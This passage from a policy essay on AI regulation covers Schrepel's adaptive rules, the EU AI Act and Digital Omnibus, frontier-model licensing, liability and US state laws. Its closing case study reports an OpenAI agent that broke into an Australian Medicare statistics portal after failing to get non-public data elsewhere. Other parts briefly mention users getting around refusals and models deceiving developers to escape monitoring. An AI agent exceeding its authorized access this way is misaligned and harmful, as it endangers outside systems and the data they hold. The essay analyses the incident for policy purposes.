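One objection to adaptive rules is that a developer planning a large training run needs to know which duties will apply when it finishes. Schrepel replies that the EU principle of legal certainty requires people to be able to know their obligations precisely, which is possible even when rules change if the law states when reviews take place, what triggers them and how changes take effect. This answers only part of the objection, because a firm may know that a review will start when the thirtieth model crosses the threshold and still not know what the new threshold will be. Schrepel also warns that constantly changing requirements would undermine business planning, so firms would need generous notice of each change.

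More ways to start a review also give lobbyists more openings. Schrepel argues that spreading this power makes capture harder, because no single office controls the process. The politics of the compute threshold give some reason to doubt this. MLex journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Together they have about a third of the EU's population, so under Schrepel's 35% rule they would need only one or two smaller allies to demand a review. That need not lead to a bad decision, and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold. But firms would supply much of the data that triggers reviews, including figures on their own compliance costs, which they have a reason to overstate.

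Small firms would have to keep up with changing rules, and the programming interface for high-risk systems is the kind of fixed cost that Schrepel criticizes in the AI Act. He answers that outdated rules are expensive too, since firms pay for pointless procedures while new risks go unaddressed, and that exemptions and simple templates can protect the smallest firms. His better argument is that fixed rules rarely get looser, because repealing them takes as much legislative effort as adopting them. Under his design, authorities would ease a duty once its cost to small firms exceeded a set share of their revenue, which would help those firms if authorities followed through.

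Schrepel concedes that authorities can count incidents and compliance costs, but not the companies that a rule stopped people from founding. He suggests comparing countries with stricter and looser rules, asking entrepreneurs and investors about projects they dropped, and watching what firms do in sandboxes that exempt them from some requirements. He considers such evidence incomplete but better than none, which seems right. He pays less attention to the harm a rule prevents, which is also missing from the data. If a rule works well, several years may pass with few incidents, which can then look like a reason to repeal it. Where the harm would be irreversible, authorities would have to rely on tests and near misses.

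The EU treaties limit the design further. Under Article 17 of the Treaty on European Union, only the Commission can propose legislation, with few exceptions, and the Parliament and the Council can only ask it to do so. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, delegated acts can change only the non-essential elements of a law. A law could therefore give member states the right to demand a review, but not the power to make the Commission propose legislation. Schrepel also wants an expert board to issue "binding recommendations" for changing the Digital Markets Act, but if a change needed legislation, the board couldn't make the Commission propose it either.

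These limits affect Schrepel's main example of why regulation should be adaptive, the AI Act's first draft, which could not accommodate ChatGPT. The categories that failed were essential parts of the law, so under his own principles only the legislature could replace them. Better monitoring and compulsory reviews might have started that work earlier, but they would not have made the legislative procedure faster.

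### Would general law be enough?

In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), Dickinson, an American legal scholar, argues that new technologies seldom need new statutes, because courts can already make people pay for the injuries they cause, enforce contracts and punish fraud. He describes a recurring pattern, from the printing press to ChatGPT, in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then legislate. He argues that legislators know too little to write good rules and that large companies shape the rules that result. He points to a Mississippi law that requires social networks to verify their users' ages. Bluesky stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon said it lacked the means to comply.

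Schrepel shares much of this diagnosis but not the conclusion. He rejects the proposed ten-year US moratorium on AI regulation as firmly as he rejects static law, because "no law leaves you with no answers at all". That objection works better against the moratorium than against Dickinson, who would keep the courts and liability. The ChatGPT episode doesn't refute Dickinson either. The EU's draft failed because it sorted AI systems by purpose, whereas a judge in a negligence case can ask whether a developer took reasonable care, whatever the model is for. But general law mostly applies after an injury, and victims are compensated only if they can prove who caused it and the defendant can pay.

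Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser are closer to Schrepel's view. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, they recall that when steam trains were new, authorities worried that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour and neglected the danger of exploding pressure vessels. Early AI rules may miss the main danger in the same way. But waiting influences how a technology develops too, so they think governments should act and then correct their mistakes.

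Schrepel takes the EU's digital laws as given, for reasons of political realism, and doesn't settle whether a government should regulate. He writes that his principles become unnecessary where regulators hold back.

### The pause and the Digital Omnibus

In 2025 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, called for a pause on the AI Act. Schrepel sympathized with Draghi's worry but argued in *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act*, published in The Regulatory Review, that a delay would leave a badly designed law unchanged. He wanted the EU to collect data on the Act's results and set thresholds for revising it, such as a number of reported incidents or a level of compliance costs for small companies.

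The EU delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties and changed other parts of the Act. The European Commission proposed the changes on 19 November 2025 in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, and the Parliament and the Council adopted the final version on 8 July 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) calls it the first substantive amendment to the Act and warns companies not to mistake it for a broad pause.

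Some of the Omnibus's changes make the Act stricter. It adds a ban, set to apply from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. For general-purpose image generators, the ban applies only if such output is reasonably foreseeable and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Other changes relax the Act or remove overlaps. AI that serves only convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. The Omnibus also moves AI in machinery largely into the EU's machinery law, and directs the Commission to identify requirements it can limit because other product laws already give equal protection.

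The new bans come close to what Schrepel means by adaptation. Apps that produce fake nude images had spread since the EU adopted the Act, and lawmakers extended the list of bans, which was already subject to yearly review. The postponement of the high-risk duties is a weaker example. Those duties had never applied, so nobody could observe their effects, and the EU delayed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The main requirements will be much the same when they take effect. The Omnibus also did not add any of the review thresholds Schrepel had asked for.

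Political pressure may also have played a part. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser note that commentators saw the Trump administration's influence in the decision to revise the Act. If the EU had announced in advance what would lead to a revision, outsiders could more easily tell whether it was responding to evidence or to lobbying.

Meanwhile, the compute threshold was still 10²⁵ on 27 July 2026. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. By April, the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

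The Commission could have changed that threshold by delegated act, without new legislation. Meanwhile, the EU took more than 40 amendments to the Act through the full legislative procedure in less than eight months. Those amendments had a deadline, because the high-risk duties would otherwise have applied six days after the Omnibus entered into force. No date or measured trigger forced a decision on the threshold. This supports Schrepel's view that a power to change a rule is not enough unless something obliges an authority to consider using it.

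## 2023–2026: The safety case for licensing and strict frontier rules

Adaptive regulation depends on learning from mistakes. People who want governments to license frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, argue that some mistakes with these models could do damage that no later correction would undo.

### What the advocates proposed

Sam Altman made the best-known call for licensing at a US Senate hearing in May 2023. He wanted a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", as Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* reports. The agency could withdraw a license from a developer that broke its safety standards. He also wanted independent audits and tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself onto other computers. In written testimony, he proposed that experts from many organizations regularly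 update the standards.

Two months later, 24 researchers from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, made the case in more detail. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) identified three problems that make frontier models hard to regulate.

The first is that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. A model's overall performance improves fairly smoothly as developers train it with more computing power, but particular skills can improve suddenly, and nobody can test for every skill. Users also find new abilities after release. For example, they discovered that language models solve more problems when told to reason step by step.

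Developers also struggle to make a released model safe. They can train it to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals. The same skill can be useful or harmful depending on who uses it, and the developer often can't see who that is.

Finally, models spread quickly. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one costs far less, so many more people can misuse one than can build one. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model (the trained parameters needed to run it) to researchers who applied for access. Within a week, people had posted the weights on several websites.

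Together, these problems mean that a developer could unknowingly release a dangerous model, and that criminals could have copies by the time anyone noticed. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that a developer may be able to restrict a released model further only if the model has not yet spread. They also argued that because new capabilities are hard to predict, rules may fail to prevent severe risks unless they require enough testing before release.

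They proposed safety standards, reporting duties that let regulators see what developers are doing, and enforcement. One way to enforce the standards was licensing, which they reserved for the riskiest activities, where evidence suggests a potential for large-scale harm and other approaches seem inadequate. They thought licensing the models of 2023 might be excessive. A license to deploy a model would work much like new drug approval. They also considered a license to develop one, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies use their models internally first.

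Anderljung and colleagues shared some of Schrepel's worries. They warned that premature rules could become rigid, that excessive rules could obstruct safety research, and that regulation can strengthen incumbents. They wanted experts to keep revising the standards, and suggested that developers repeat a lighter risk assessment of released models about every three months. Their proposal is quite different from the fixed rules Schrepel criticizes, although it sets no thresholds that would oblige a regulator to act.

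Altman has since changed his mind, telling senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI, the Washington Post reported. In January 2024, Anderljung and his co-author Anton Korinek, an economist, repeated the case for targeted regulation in Lawfare. Anderljung also co-wrote *From Principles to Rules* (2024), which recommends that regulators start with broad principles, supervise developers closely and make the rules more specific as they learn.

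The demand for licensing now comes mainly from outside AI companies. The campaign group ControlAI proposes a three-tiered system that would cover models before, during and after development. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, called for licensing of frontier AI in the Guardian in 2026, according to AInauten.

### The same premise, different conclusions

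Schrepel and the advocates of licensing agree that nobody can reliably predict what AI will be able to do. Schrepel concludes that detailed rules written in advance won't work as intended, while the advocates conclude that some checks have to come before release, because the first evidence of harm could be a catastrophe.

Schrepel does not appear to have written directly about frontier licensing or catastrophic risk since 2023, when he and Pentland opposed forced licensing unless strictly necessary. How his later proposals apply to these questions must therefore be inferred from his general arguments.

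The two conclusions are partly compatible, since a legislature could require tests before release and let an agency revise them as it learns. The disagreement is about which mistakes are harder to reverse. A government can repeal a bad license requirement, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Schrepel could answer that a bad requirement may also do permanent damage, because in a market with increasing returns, a company that misses its chance may never get another. That harm is real, but a less competitive market is a much smaller loss than an engineered pandemic. The strength of the case for licensing therefore depends on how likely such a disaster is. GovAI's *Frontier AI Regulation*, a summary of the 2023 proposal, called the probability that the next generation of models would have such dangerous capabilities "ambiguous", but high enough to justify targeted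 regulation.

Unpredictability is also a problem for licensing. An agency that doesn't know which abilities to test for may approve a dangerous model, and its approval could make people less careful. In *An FDA for AI*, Carpenter and Ezell concluded that simply copying the drug approval system would suit frontier models poorly. Drug makers test a defined product on patients for a known disease, but a frontier model has no single use, its developers keep modifying it, and other companies build on it. Better tests would reduce this difficulty, but they would also help a regulator that relied on disclosure.

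### When liability is not enough

Courts can deter carelessness without licenses by making companies pay for the harm they cause. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, explained when this works better than regulation. Liability has the advantage when companies understand their own risks better than a regulator would. It is also cheaper to run, since courts get involved only after an accident. But regulation works better when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or when victims are unlikely to sue, for instance because they can't trace the source. Shavell concluded that society often needs both.

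For example, a firm with €10 billion in assets might have a 1% chance each year of causing a €50 billion accident. The expected harm would be €500 million a year, but the firm can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss would be only €100 million. If a precaution costing €200 million a year would prevent the accident, society would gain from it, but the firm would save money by skipping it. A rule requiring the precaution would solve this problem. Compulsory insurance might too, if an insurer were willing to cover the whole €50 billion.

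Shavell's point about knowledge favors Schrepel, because AI developers know far more about their models than officials do, and officials may require the wrong precaution. The point about assets favors the advocates of regulation, but not licensing in particular, because compulsory tests, audits or security measures could also make the firm take the precaution.

This reasoning is a problem for Schrepel's view that the largest firms should carry the heaviest duties. A start-up with €10 million in assets has even less to lose from a €50 billion accident than the firm in the example, so liability deters it less. Exempting start-ups makes sense as long as only rich companies can afford to build dangerous models, but it becomes riskier as training gets cheaper.

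Competition law can't replace safety rules either, because it targets market power, which doesn't determine whether a developer's models are safe. A small developer can release a dangerous model without breaking any competition rule. The stronger enforcement Schrepel wants may still be good for consumers.

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, made an early case for using both competition policy and regulation. They argued that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly, in which one company can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. Training such a model is expensive, but serving one more customer costs little, so the average cost falls as the company grows. They wanted competition authorities to keep the market open to new entrants, and especially to stop leading developers from extending their power into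 the products that others build on their models. They also wanted regulators to set standards for the most capable models, covering safety, privacy, reliability and other aspects of quality, because a company with few rivals has less reason to please its customers. They expected strong competition among models behind the frontier and saw less need for competition policy there.

The two kinds of policy can conflict. Vipra and Korinek noted that competitive pressure may lead developers to release models sooner and spend less on safety, while a dominant developer would bear more of the cost of its own accidents. But if most of the economy relied on one model, a single flaw could cause failures in many sectors at once. Breaking up a dominant developer could therefore reduce the risk of widespread failure but weaken the incentive to invest in safety, which is a reason to set safety standards directly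 instead of relying on market structure to make models safe.

### Would licensing protect the leaders?

Even some supporters of licensing share Schrepel's suspicion that it serves large firms. An essay from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concludes that some licensing of frontier development will probably be needed, but warns that companies have a conflict of interest when they help set the terms.

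The usual reply is that governments can limit the duties to the largest developers. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that frontier rules cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. This deals with most of the worry about fixed costs, because a start-up below the threshold would not need a license.

A size threshold does less to limit delay and agency discretion. A young company that grows past the threshold would have to wait for approval from an agency that its established rivals already know well. But a wait could also hurt the leaders. A six-month wait would be twice the gap that Raschka found between the best closed models and the best open-weight one, so a foreign rival that needed no license could catch up. Altman's change of mind also makes it less plausible that licensing mainly benefits incumbents, since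 OpenAI was still a leading developer when he turned against licensing.

The short gap is also a problem for the safety case. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues observed that other developers commonly matched or improved on new results within one to two years. If followers now need only about three months, licensing the leader gives a government much less time before others catch up. An American license also can't stop a Chinese company from publishing its model weights for anyone to download. Licensing would still let a government catch dangers at the most advanced developers first, but containing them for long would require international agreement.

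### What American rules require

American legislators have not adopted licensing. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a stricter frontier bill. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* calls the law that followed its "weaker sequel". The three state laws and one voluntary agreement below all let a developer release a model without permission:

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Permission before release? | Sensors | Triggers |
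|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | Incident reports and regular summaries of risks from internal use | Yearly review of key definitions from 2027, but no measured threshold |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No | Incident reports | None among its main duties |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | No | Incident reports, and yearly audits from 2028 | None among its main duties |
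| White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | No | Outside auditors | None among its main commitments |

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold, and puts most of its duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. These duties are ex ante, but a developer that has disclosed a risk may still release the model unless its own framework prohibits it.

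Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes this approach as starting with transparency to build the evidence for future regulation. That is close to what Schrepel wants, and SB 53 has some of the mechanisms for it. Companies must describe in their frameworks how they will update them, including any criteria that trigger an update. From 2027, a state department must also recommend every year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and its developers. But the companies choose their own criteria, and the legislature can ignore the department's recommendations. The legislature also acknowledged that smaller companies' models may in future pose catastrophic risks that require another law.

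The main weakness is verification. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The information companies report under the law is of little use if they can misreport it.

New York's law also requires published frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' "New York RAISE Act" (November 2026). Illinois's law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026).

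The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (December 2026) that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had agreed under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Audits could provide the independent data that SB 53 lacks, but a company can leave a voluntary agreement when its terms become inconvenient.

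### A test case: the Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent was researching medical spending and had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent was an internal system without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI confirms in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that the breach happened during internal training and evaluation.

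OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, 29 days later, on 10 September, and said it had found no evidence that its agent had seen patient records. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the company had wanted to finish its investigation first and later admitted that it should have shared early findings sooner. The government was slow as well. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office did not hear of the breach for nine days.

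A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of this delay. If California's 15-day limit had applied from 12 August, the report would have been due on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI sent its email. But the limit starts when the developer discovers an incident, so it would not have affected the first 54 days.

The breach probably would not have counted as a critical safety incident under SB 53 anyway. The definition covers loss of control only if it causes death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without causing such harm, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk, and the accounts of the breach describe nothing like that. Even if the breach had been reportable, the report would have gone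 to California's Office of Emergency Services, which has no duty to alert a foreign government.

This is a serious gap in a system meant to help regulators learn from experience, because near misses are the safest evidence they can get about catastrophic risks. A broader definition would produce many trivial reports, but it could require developers to report any unauthorized access to an outside system and tell its owner directly.

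The breach gives mixed support to licensing. The harm seems to have been small, so reporting after the event was tolerable in this case. A deployment license would not have prevented the breach, because OpenAI had not released the agent. A development license might have, if the regulator had thought to require limits on the agent's internet access. Schrepel and Pentland's "innovation first" principle no longer rules out precautions against hacking by AI agents, because that risk is now documented. The automated audit trails they wanted major developers to maintain might have alerted OpenAI well before those 54 days had passed.
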